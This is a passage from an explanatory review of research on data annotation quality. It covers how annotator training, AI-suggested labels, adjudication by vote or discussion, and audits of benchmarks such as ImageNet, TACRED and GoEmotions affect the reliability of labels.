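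The gap between Democrats and Republicans almost disappeared in their predictions. For statements with a Democratic point of view, the median rating was 0.78 among Democrats and 0.63 among Republicans, while the median predictions were 0.56 and 0.54. For statements with a Republican point of view, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01. A smaller second experiment, in which participants made separate predictions for each party, gave similar results. A bonus for accurate predictions made no noteworthy difference.

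Yet the two parties partly agreed on a wrong answer. Participants rated the Democratic statements about 0.67 on average, but their average prediction was about 0.58. They had exaggerated how firmly Republicans would reject these statements. Jakobsen and colleagues had chosen only statements that could count as arguments under their definition, so by that standard the predictions for these statements were further from the correct answer than the ratings were.

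The method can still be useful when a developer has few annotators. In random samples from their data with fewer than 19 annotators per item, Jakobsen and colleagues found that predictions came closer than ratings to the average of the whole group. Most developers use far fewer annotators than that. When all the annotators came from one party, predictions kept this advantage in larger samples too. The test covered four statements, chosen because a pilot study had shown political bias on them, so the benefit is probably smaller on ordinary items.

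Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to know which groups matter and describe them to the annotators. A difference that nobody has thought of will remain. The method is even less suited to finding developer bias, because participants predicted the answers of people who had the same instructions. If the video company asked its annotators how others would apply the slur rule to a friendly comment, they would correctly predict "abusive".

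Sap and colleagues also asked about other people, with different results. When annotators had no information about a tweet's author, they were much more likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend anyone than that it offended them. To answer a question about "anyone", annotators have to consider the most sensitive reader they can imagine, rather than the middle of the group, as they would for a question about the average. A developer that wants annotators to set aside their own view therefore has to decide whose view they should use instead.

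### What annotators learn by labelling

Annotators keep learning after their training ends. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who labelled 1,021 AI-generated conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators chose from 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described the intentions and consequences in their own words. Ten were psychologists or communication experts. The other 15 were teenagers, parents of teenagers and teachers, whom the researchers classed as non-experts.

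After a training session on the definitions, each annotator labelled 30 conversations, then 174 or 175 others, and finally the first 30 again from scratch. The repeated sets covered 150 conversations in total. The researchers held a calibration session after the first round but discussed no examples, to avoid influencing particular answers.

The annotators' average time per conversation fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. They also rated their own competence more highly. But agreement between annotators hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the last. Agreement rose slightly among experts (from 0.383 to 0.405) but not among non-experts (0.290 and 0.286).

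Many labels changed even though the total number stayed almost the same. On average, annotators kept 65 per cent of their original labels for a technique when they saw the conversations again. They kept about three-quarters of the labels for flattery but only 40.8 per cent of those for "liking", a vaguer category. In 15 cases, they changed "liking" to "labelling", another of the 20 techniques. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators had learned to replace broad impressions with more specific categories.

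To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, 30 labelled conversations as examples and had it label the conversations from the main phase. Its answers matched the annotators' labels slightly better when the examples came from the last round, with the overlap score rising from 0.521 to 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the labels also gave a slight improvement.

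This is weak evidence of better labels, because the test labels came from the same 25 people. If the annotators had settled into new habits during the main phase, their last labels would resemble the test labels more closely whether or not those habits were good. Markiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct labels for comparison. They also had no group that repeated the first 30 conversations without the practice in between, so some of the changes may come from the calibration session or from seeing the same texts twice.

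In interviews, five of the annotators described going back to statements that had seemed neutral to look for hidden intent, and reinterpreting irony as manipulation. Several said they had begun to notice manipulation in everyday life. They may have become better at recognising it, or too quick to see it. Either way, they had practised for weeks with the developer's 20 techniques, and most said their competence grew from constantly consulting the developer's definitions and examples.

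If those definitions were faulty, practice could make annotators more confident in them. This is a particular risk when a company asks experienced annotators to review its guideline. They know the material best, but they have also had the most time to get used to the company's categories. Newcomers may more easily notice that a category is strange.

### Annotators who know the subject or the community

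Annotators who already know the material may need less training. For word meanings, Bayerl and Paul found average agreement of 88 per cent among experts and 73 per cent among novices. But prior knowledge can also lead annotators to a different answer, which may be right or wrong depending on the construct.

Van der Velden and colleagues ran an experiment on political statements in the Netherlands, which they repeated in the United States. They found that people who knew more about politics were more likely to read a position into a sentence that did not state one explicitly. For example, if a politician remarks that too many boats arrive every summer, a knowledgeable annotator may label this as opposition to immigration, while another sees only a comment about boats.

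Under a strict linguistic definition, the second annotator is right, because the sentence contains no explicit position. If the researchers want to know how the public will understand the remark, the first may be right. Training annotators to apply the strict definition would raise agreement by teaching the knowledgeable ones to ignore what they know. Van der Velden and colleagues instead recommend that researchers use a wider variety of annotators, record their characteristics and include these in the analysis. They also found that the Dutch and American results differed, so a pool of annotators that works in one country may not suit another.

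It is not always obvious who the experts are. Markiewicz and colleagues counted psychologists as experts and teenagers as non-experts, although the conversations were about influencing teenagers. Teenagers may understand better than psychologists how a message from a classmate comes across, even if they may not know the names of the techniques. The psychologists agreed with one another more than the teenagers did, but this may reflect their shared professional vocabulary as much as better judgement.

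The two groups also differed at first in how many influence techniques they marked per conversation, with experts averaging 2.06 and non-experts 2.68. By the last round, most of this gap had closed, with averages of 2.29 and 2.51. Each group may have corrected its own tendency to mark too few or too many, or some of the non-experts (teenagers, parents and teachers) may have stopped marking things that the experts missed. It is unclear from the averages which happened, and agreement across all annotators barely rose.

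Community members are likely to recognise harmless uses of slurs and dialect that outsiders miss. However, Chance and colleagues found that they may disagree strongly among themselves. They also cannot use their knowledge if the guideline overrides it.

Specialist knowledge does not guarantee fair results. Waseem and Hovy, and the student who reviewed their labels, knew more about the subject than most crowdworkers. Sap and colleagues trained a model on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and ran it on other tweets. On average, the model gave tweets in African American English (AAE) a 17.5 per cent probability of being sexist, compared with 8.2 per cent for tweets in white-aligned English. When they grouped tweets by their authors' stated race instead, the averages were much closer, at 10.0 and 8.4 per cent.

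The labels may not have caused the disparity. On test tweets from the original dataset, the model wrongly labelled tweets as sexist at almost the same rate for both dialects (2.8 and 2.7 per cent). Two users had written 70 per cent of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and a single user had written 99 per cent of the racist ones. A model trained on so few authors may learn their usual subjects and expressions instead of sexism or racism. Sap and colleagues therefore advise caution about these results. If the choice of tweets caused the disparity, an expert reviewer could have correctly approved every label and still not prevented it.

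### Training annotators to question the guideline

Practicing with reference answers, seeing information about authors or predicting other people's answers can weaken an annotator's own bias. But the developer writes the reference answers, selects the information and chooses the groups whose answers annotators should predict. If the developer makes a mistake in any of these, better training will make annotators repeat it more consistently.

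None of these studies tested training that let annotators challenge the guideline itself. Annotators in the experiment by Sap and colleagues could reject an estimate of the author's dialect or race, but not the advice about which words are harmless. Markiewicz and colleagues let annotators ask questions and leave comments, but did not measure whether this changed the definitions. Related research on workers' say in their tasks includes *When Workers Want to Say No* (2024), a paper on critical consciousness and workplace democracy in data work, which Munir and colleagues cite.

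The video company could run such a test itself by dividing new annotators at random into two groups and giving both the guideline with the slur rule. The first group would practise against the answer key as usual. The second would practise on the same comments, but the trainer would also explain that the purpose is to hide hostility and leave friendly comments alone. The second group would still label by the guideline, but would separately flag any comment for which it seemed to defeat the purpose, and give a reason.

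Both groups would then label the same 1,000 comments. Outsiders who understood the purpose but had not read the guideline would judge the flagged comments and a sample of the others. The company could count how many of the 100 friendly comments with slurs the second group flagged, and how many of its other flags the outsiders rejected. Because the flags are separate from the labels, annotators could object without lowering the agreement coefficient or failing a gold item.

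The company would have to pay for the extra time and promise not to penalise objections, since annotators who fear a ban will flag very little. It should also not assume that a rule is sound because few comments are flagged. In the face project in Sofia, annotators found the client's ethnic categories obvious. If the second group found the slur rule equally obvious, it would flag few comments even though the rule was wrong.

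## Experiments on review, suggested labels and adjudication

Someone who checks annotators' work may notice a fault in a rule that seemed obviously right to the annotators, depending partly on what the checker sees. In double-labelling, the second annotator sees only the item. A reviewer sees the item and its existing label. An adjudicator usually sees only the items on which annotators disagreed, along with their conflicting labels.

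### Why a visible label can anchor the reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially a plausible one. A reviewer who sees a comment already labelled "abusive" only has to decide whether that label is acceptable, while an annotator with a blank form has to work out whether the comment is abusive. If the comment is ambiguous, either label may seem acceptable, and the reviewer will approve whichever is already there.

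*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons, drawn from research on how people check the coding of survey answers. Accepting a label usually takes less effort than correcting it, and reviewers may trust the label's source or assume that it follows some logic. An earlier study it cites found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a program's labels and more random when they labelled from scratch.

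Most of the recent experiments concern labels suggested by an AI system, because many developers now have a model label the data first and pay people to check its labels. Reviewers may trust a colleague more or less than a machine, so the results may not fully apply to the review of human labels.

### Checking an AI system's answers

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI" next to it, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves and included errors typical of language models, so they controlled where the errors occurred. Experts had already provided the correct figures.

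The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Separately, half were offered a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Participants corrected 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to recognise, even though every screen showed a summary of them. Reviewers who miss most breaches of a written rule seem unlikely to notice that a rule itself is wrong.

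Anchoring may not explain the 31 per cent, because no group worked without suggestions and the rules may have been hard to apply. On one table, the suggestion was correct, but confirming it required knowledge of two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. Participants evidently did not accept every suggestion, and those who lacked the necessary knowledge both accepted wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones.

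Having to type in a correction made participants reject fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others). A statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference in accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

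Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Three errors in a row did not make participants noticeably more careful, although the task may have been too short for habits to form.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed AI favourably, and although they also rejected more correct suggestions, they were more accurate overall. The pattern remained when Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, though some other trait could still explain it. They warn that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may overlook errors when they check automated systems themselves.

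### Suggestions in matters of judgement

The emissions figures had correct answers, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggested labels on a more subjective task. The task was to label 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had devised 20 topic labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt without help, while other groups of five saw labels suggested by the language models GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

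Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With GPT-4's suggestions, that share was between 81 and 87 per cent, whether or not the suggestions were labelled as AI-generated. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 to 38 per cent when the program highlighted the suggested labels in advance.

The suggestions also changed the results. Unassisted annotators found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A health department planning a campaign could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

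Schroeder and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored much higher against labels that its own suggestions had influenced, with an average F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against unassisted labels. A developer who saw only the higher score would think that people had independently confirmed the model's work.

The experiment had no correct labels for comparison, so some suggestions may have improved the annotators' answers. Unassisted annotators often disagreed, so the suggestions could have helped them notice something they had missed. But annotators with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, while their results on test questions did not change significantly, so their confidence is poor evidence that the labels improved.

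An experiment on hiring shows more directly that a suggestion can introduce bias, because it included a comparison group that saw no suggestions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applications with simulated AI recommendations that were biased to different degrees. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed severely biased ones around 90 per cent of the time. Choosing job candidates is, however, a different task from labelling data.

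Some developers have reported that suggestions did little harm. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech in posts that combine text and images, had annotators work with hints from a model and then label 500 new items without them. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. But hints could change which labels annotators agree on without changing how often they agree. The annotators had also already worked with the hints, and may have learned to label as the model does. A better test would be to give the same items to two groups, one with hints and one without, and compare their labels.

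Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a model's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. The annotators agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement was only slightly lower, but the work took about 50 per cent longer. The researchers therefore chose the review method for another 160 texts. With two annotators and so few texts, the test could easily have missed a moderate anchoring effect from the model's labels.

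### Whose assumptions a suggested label carries

Because models follow the guideline in their prompt, a reviewer at the video company would probably see the slur rule in the guideline and again in the suggested label. If the prompt doesn't define abuse, the model applies its own definition, which neither the company nor the annotators chose.

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (an F1 score of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of unassisted annotators (0.47 and 0.44). The models may therefore have shared an interpretation of the labels that differed from the annotators'. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 when annotators had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's interpretation of this label differed from the annotators' and that the annotators moved towards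 it.

Models can also err consistently in one direction. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that language models overrated how well passages answered a search query, often with high confidence. A passage's length and superficial features of its wording also affected the scores. Reviewers of such scores would see the same generous standard on item after item. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators, recommends treating the model as "part of the instrument" rather than as a transparent source of data.

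A model can influence labels even if annotators never see its suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) labelled short sentences for the language-learning company Duolingo according to what each reveals about the speaker. They had GPT-4o look for patterns in existing labels, and language experts used its observations to write a more detailed guideline. Under the new guideline, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

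The experts could reject the model's observations, which gave them more control than reviewers have over hundreds of separate suggestions. But a mistake they accepted could affect every later label. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (a kappa above 0.9) but hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). The sample deliberately included many items where the model had disagreed with the old labels, so these figures probably overstate the change in the whole dataset.

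### Majority vote or discussion

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority voting with discussion as ways to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs of the eye on a five-point scale. They then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

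Individually, the specialists had identified between 74.4 and 82.1 per cent of the cases that the consensus classed as moderate or worse, and by majority vote they had identified 88.1 per cent. They identified the remaining 11.9 per cent only through discussion. The consensus differed from the majority grade for 113 of 1,813 images and was more severe for 97 of these. The specialists disagreed partly because dust spots and marks from the camera lens resembled signs of disease, a confusion they could resolve together.

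These figures rest on the assumption that the consensus was correct, so they cannot show how often discussion led the specialists to the wrong grade. One specialist's original grades matched the consensus better than the others' did (a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80), perhaps because that specialist was the best grader or the most persuasive.

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) used two separate panels to test whether discussion gives reproducible results. Three radiologists from each panel read each of 1,100 chest X-rays. Each group of three then discussed its disagreements in up to two rounds of anonymous written comments. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between single readers from different panels, and between the two panels under three ways of combining their readings.

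| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Present if any reader saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures and fluid in the lungs were the only findings for which discussion was clearly better than voting. Fractures are easy to miss, but readers can hardly deny one once someone points it out, so recording a fracture whenever any reader reported one worked just as well as discussion. Agreement on nodules fell because one panel more often recorded a possible nodule when it was unsure.

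The two panels also reached opposite conclusions about whether one X-ray showed a collapsed lung. A developer with a single panel would have received a definite answer and no sign that another panel might reject it. The study measured reliability rather than accuracy because it lacked more detailed scans that could show which panel was right.

### Does discussion correct errors or favour senior people?

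Some radiologists in the X-ray study changed their judgements because of evidence. Two of three had judged one patient's heart to be of normal size, until the third measured it against the width of the chest and convinced them otherwise. A majority vote would have overruled the radiologist who had measured it. Duggan and colleagues hid the radiologists' identities so that a dominant one would have less influence.

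In other panels, the outcome can depend on members' status or on how many of them hold a view. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a panel in which one member had limited clinical experience. Another member said that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion, even though a facilitator made sure that everyone could speak. The paper also cites research in which a majority vote was about as accurate as a forced consensus.

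Adjudication rules may even require dissenters to give way. For *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, seven specialists assessed each case. If no diagnosis had a majority, the minority had to choose among the options that the majority still considered possible. Dissenters could send the others a written argument, but had to conform if nobody in the majority changed their mind within seven days. The resulting consensus can therefore hide remaining disagreement.

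In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists examined 792 skin lesions and all agreed on 53.5 per cent. In the 9.1 per cent without a majority, the most experienced pathologist determined the label. This is a reasonable way to reach a decision, but it means the labels for the hardest cases reflect one person's standard.

Meeting in person may matter less than the rules a panel follows. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* compared panels that used an online tool with one that followed the in-person procedure. Their grades were very similar (weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96). Panels that also used a checklist of visible features needed fewer rounds to agree. None of these studies varied only the panel members' seniority, so they cannot show how often senior members prevail when they are wrong.

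### The items nobody discusses

Adjudicators usually review only the items on which annotators disagree, so they don't catch a mistake that every annotator made. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of eye disease in Liberia, two optometrists graded the photographs and a senior specialist decided only the cases on which they differed. If both missed the same early sign of disease, the photograph kept the wrong grade.

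The problem is worse when a model is one of the two graders. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the staff of a national screening programme. For images that specialists did not adjudicate, the researchers took the grade that the algorithm and the human grader agreed on as the correct answer, so any mistake they shared counted as correct for both.

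Discussion can prompt a panel to recheck items on which its members agreed if it reveals that they have been using different definitions. In the study by Krause and colleagues, some of the specialists grading a related condition had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), although the protocol allowed only one. After the specialists noticed this, they reassessed every image that might show the condition. If all three had used the wrong distance, there would have been no disagreement to reveal the error.

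Careful adjudication can also reinforce different standards. Krause and colleagues applied the two-diameter rule for a condition in the dataset used to adjust their model, and the one-diameter rule for the same condition in the dataset used to test it. Specialists adjudicated both datasets, but a deposit one and a half diameters from the centre counted only in the first.

### What checking costs

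Few of these studies report prices. Beck and colleagues paid each participant £1.95 for ten tables, or about 20 pence per table for a single review. Schroeder and colleagues instead reported time, which averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Annotators with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may explain the difference, but there was no sign that suggestions saved time.

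Suppose reviewing a comment at the video company takes two-thirds as long as labelling it, as Langner and colleagues found. Labelling 1,000 comments once and reviewing them all then takes as much work as labelling 1,667. Double-labelling them takes about a quarter more work, with 2,000 labels and about 95 decisions by an adjudicator if the annotators disagree as often as in the earlier example. If review saves no time, as Schroeder and colleagues found, the two methods take nearly the same amount of work, and the main argument for showing reviewers a label no longer applies.

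Discussion among specialists takes much more work than a majority vote. In the X-ray study, a majority vote required three readings per image from each panel, while discussion could bring the total to nine. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 images to choose their model's settings, equivalent to 0.22 per cent of the training images. They did not change the labels of the 1.6 million training images.

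### The order of checks

Anchoring is easiest to avoid if annotators record their own judgement before they see anyone else's. The developer can still show them a model's suggestions afterwards. In *The Medical Scribe* (Shafran, Du and colleagues, 2020), annotators marked the medical conditions mentioned in conversations between doctors and patients, but often overlooked rare mentions. A program searched for conditions using a Google database and showed annotators the results only as they were submitting their work. In a controlled experiment, this raised recall by 0.10. The researchers did not use the suggestions for their test data.

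*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that experts who label without help make many errors. Under its proposal, experts decide which information matters, and a model then only searches for it. This prevents the model from choosing the criteria, but the experts' own assumptions will affect every result. Another way to address unaided errors is to show annotators suggestions only after they have recorded their own labels.

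Gao and colleagues also had annotators label first. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the items on which the model and the annotator disagreed. In unclear cases, the annotator's label stood. This rule prevents a merely plausible suggestion from replacing the annotator's label, but it also preserves any mistake the annotator made by following the guideline.

For the video company, the experiments support having two annotators label independently, saving both labels, and only then showing them a model's suggestions. The annotators should record any change and the reason for it. They could discuss the remaining disagreements anonymously before a senior person gives an opinion. None of the studies compared this whole sequence with another, so the company would have to test it on a sample first.

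The company should also set aside money to check a sample of the comments on which the annotators agreed, because these will include most of the friendly comments that contain slurs. Outsiders should label that sample without seeing the guideline or the existing labels, since a reviewer who sees "abusive" next to a slur may well approve that label.

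## Audits of finished labels and of reported quality control

Outsiders can also check a dataset after its developer publishes it. Some auditors relabel part of the data and count how often they disagree with the existing labels. Others read what developers write about their annotators, guidelines and quality checks.

### How an audit's design affects its result

An auditor who relabels data has to choose which items to check, who should judge them and by what standard. Suppose the video company has labelled 100,000 comments under the slur rule, with two annotators who make mistakes as often as in the earlier example and an adjudicator who follows the guideline. About 250 of the final labels depart from the guideline. But 10,200 labels are wrong when measured against the company's purpose of hiding hostile comments, and 9,975 of these are on friendly comments with slurs.

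If the auditor draws 500 comments at random, she will find about one error when she judges them by the guideline and about 51 when she judges them by the purpose. From those 51 errors, she can estimate that between 8 and 13 per cent of all the labels are wrong.

Random samples waste effort when errors are rare, so many auditors have a model predict the labels and check only the items where its prediction differs from the label. This method is good at finding annotators' slips but poor at finding developer bias. The predictions of a model that has learned the slur rule will match the 9,975 wrong labels, so the auditor won't check them. They will differ from the 250 labels that depart from the guideline, including 25 on friendly comments with slurs that are correct only because both annotators mistakenly failed to apply the rule. An auditor who applied the guideline would replace those 25 correct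 labels with wrong ones.

An auditor who collects one new label per item will mistake some changes of mind for errors in the old labels. For *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

### Errors in widely used test sets

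Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used benchmark datasets of images, text and sound. For each dataset, they used a model to predict every item's label without training it on that item. They used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many items, starting with those where the predicted probability of another label most exceeded that of the given label.

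Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item, except in the two datasets with the most flags, where they judged only a random sample of the flagged items. They saw example items from both categories and chose the existing label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, the crowdworkers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged errors.

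The resulting error rate averaged 3.3 per cent across the ten datasets. It ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the items the model had not flagged.

In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the crowdworkers rejected 2,916 of 5,440 flagged labels. A majority preferred the model's suggestion in 1,428 of these cases and said that both labels applied in another 597. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so these 597 errors result from the developer's assumption that a photograph shows one thing, and a more careful annotator could not have avoided them. Otherwise, the audit tested whether items fitted the existing categories, not whether the categories were sensible.

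Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another image dataset. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. This fits the simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, in which models learned patterned errors in the labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled images became 6 per cent more prevalent in ImageNet, a small model would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels, though the larger one would still score higher on the original labels.

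### Several error rates for one dataset

TACRED is a dataset of 106,264 sentences, each with two marked words or phrases. Crowdworkers chose a label for the relation between the two, such as "city of birth" for a person and a city, or marked them as unrelated. The table shows how much the estimated error rate has depended on the design of the check.

| Audit | Sentences checked | Standard | Labels rejected or changed |
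|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED's developers (2017) | 300 at random | Their own view of the correct label | 6.7% |
| Alt and colleagues, hard sentences | About 5,000 on which at least half of 49 models contradicted the label | Original guideline | 50–52% |
| Alt and colleagues, comparison group | About 1,000 on which at least 39 of the 49 models matched the label | Original guideline | 8–9% |
| Stoica and colleagues | All 91,467 that remained after exclusions | Revised definitions | 23.9% |

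Chance cannot explain the gap between the first figure and the last, because a random sample of 300 with 6.7 per cent errors implies a rate of about 4 to 10 per cent for the whole dataset. Most of the gap must come from differences in the judges and their standards. Klie and colleagues, however, cite these figures as a lesson in using large enough samples.

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) had linguists check crowdworkers' labels after practising on 500 sentences. Two linguists labelled each sentence by the original guideline, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected, for example, a label that gave Havana as a man's city of residence because he "was arrested at the Havana airport". After the corrections, the average F1 score of 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. The audit shows that crowdworkers often misapplied the guideline to hard sentences, but it could not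 show whether the guideline was right, because the linguists had to follow it too.

For *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) changed some of the label definitions and then had crowdworkers relabel the whole dataset. They widened the label for the city of an organisation's headquarters, for example, to cover any city where it had an office. The original label on a sentence about a branch office could therefore be correct under the old definition but count among the 23.9 per cent of labels that Stoica and colleagues describe as incorrect. Calling all of these labels incorrect overstates the case. However, they also removed more than 13,000 sentences because annotators found those kinds of sentence confusing, and the error rate among those may have been higher.

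The changed definitions also account for part of the improvement in models' scores. Three models had F1 scores 13.2 to 15.6 points higher when trained and tested on the new labels than on the old ones. The gain fell to 5.3 to 9.9 points when Stoica and colleagues left out the relations they had redefined.

The two audits treat the same kind of phrase differently. When a sentence called a man a "native of Potomac", the linguists recorded Potomac as both his birthplace and his place of residence. Stoica and colleagues made a rule that "native" indicates birth and never residence. The rule makes labels more uniform, which was the main reason for their changes, and their annotators reached a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.54 in the original project. But uniformity does not make the labels more useful. For example, a user who wants to know where companies have their headquarters is worse off with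 the new definition.

When auditors strictly enforce their own definitions, as Stoica and colleagues did, the audit replaces one developer's assumptions with another's. Annotators needed a perfect score on a qualification test, and one sentence in five was a gold item that the researchers had labelled themselves. The researchers rejected the work of the roughly one in ten annotators who scored 80 per cent or less on the gold items.

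It also uncovered errors that training the original annotators could not have prevented. TACRED's developers had sorted the marked words into types, such as person or organisation, and offered annotators only the relations that suited those types. Stoica and colleagues found a wrong type in about 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000 sentences. In one case, the Thomas More Law Center was marked as a person. Annotators who understood such a sentence could not choose the right relation, because it was not on their list, and two careful annotators would probably have agreed on "no relation".

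### Missing context in GoEmotions

In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) presented 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They reported, based on a statistical analysis, that the annotations were of high quality. Surge AI, which sells data labelling, later asked its own annotators whether the labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and the annotators found strong errors in 308.

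Surge AI had a commercial reason to find fault, and it began the audit after noticing problems while training a model on the data. Its annotators also saw the existing labels, so anchoring would make them accept too many, although knowing that their employer suspected the dataset could make them reject too many. But the sample was random and large enough to rule out a low error rate by the audit's standard, and many of the published examples are hard to dispute as errors. For instance, the comment "daaaaaamn girl!" was labelled "anger", and "hell yeah my brother" was labelled "annoyance".

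Surge AI blames two decisions by the developers. They showed annotators each comment without the name of the forum or the post it answered, and they used only native English speakers from India, although much of the material is American slang, politics and jokes. The developers in effect assumed that a comment's emotion is clear from its text and that any native speaker can recognise it. Annotators who all lack the same background can easily make the same mistake, such as treating any swear word as a sign of anger.

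This explanation is plausible, but Surge AI did not test it. To test it, Surge AI would have had to give the same comments to Indian and American annotators, with and without the context, and compare the four sets of labels. The audit shows that many labels look wrong to people who know Reddit well, but not how many errors each decision caused.

### Recent audits of language-model benchmarks

Audits from 2025 and 2026 have found high error rates in some of the tests that developers use to compare language models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers had chosen questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the sample was not random. The research organisation FutureHouse stated in July 2025 that about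 30 per cent of the test's chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test, cites that announcement.

Some of the physics questions had a different fault. One, about metal fatigue, assumed a limit of ten million load cycles without stating it, although one million is equally standard. The official answer is correct under that assumption, so a reviewer who assumed the same limit would approve it. A model that used the other limit would lose the point without making a mistake.

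The highest rates come from two datasets for translating English sentences into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42.5 per cent of 275 items from one and 42 per cent of 100 items from the other. Leading language models were 11 to 23 percentage points more accurate when scored against the corrected answers. The researchers checked whether each formula correctly expressed its sentence, so the audit mainly tested accuracy within the existing task.

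*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes three kinds of error in a test of medical calculations. In one, the language model GPT-4 appears to have extracted the wrong value from a patient's record, confusing haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the developers' program for a coma score counted one value twice. In the third, the question doesn't fit the patient, for example when it asks for a correction meant for high blood sugar but the patient's blood sugar is low. For such cases, the researchers propose changing the answer to "not applicable". Rereading the patient's record would expose the first error, but the second and third come from the developers' formulas and questions, so an audit finds them only if it checks those too.

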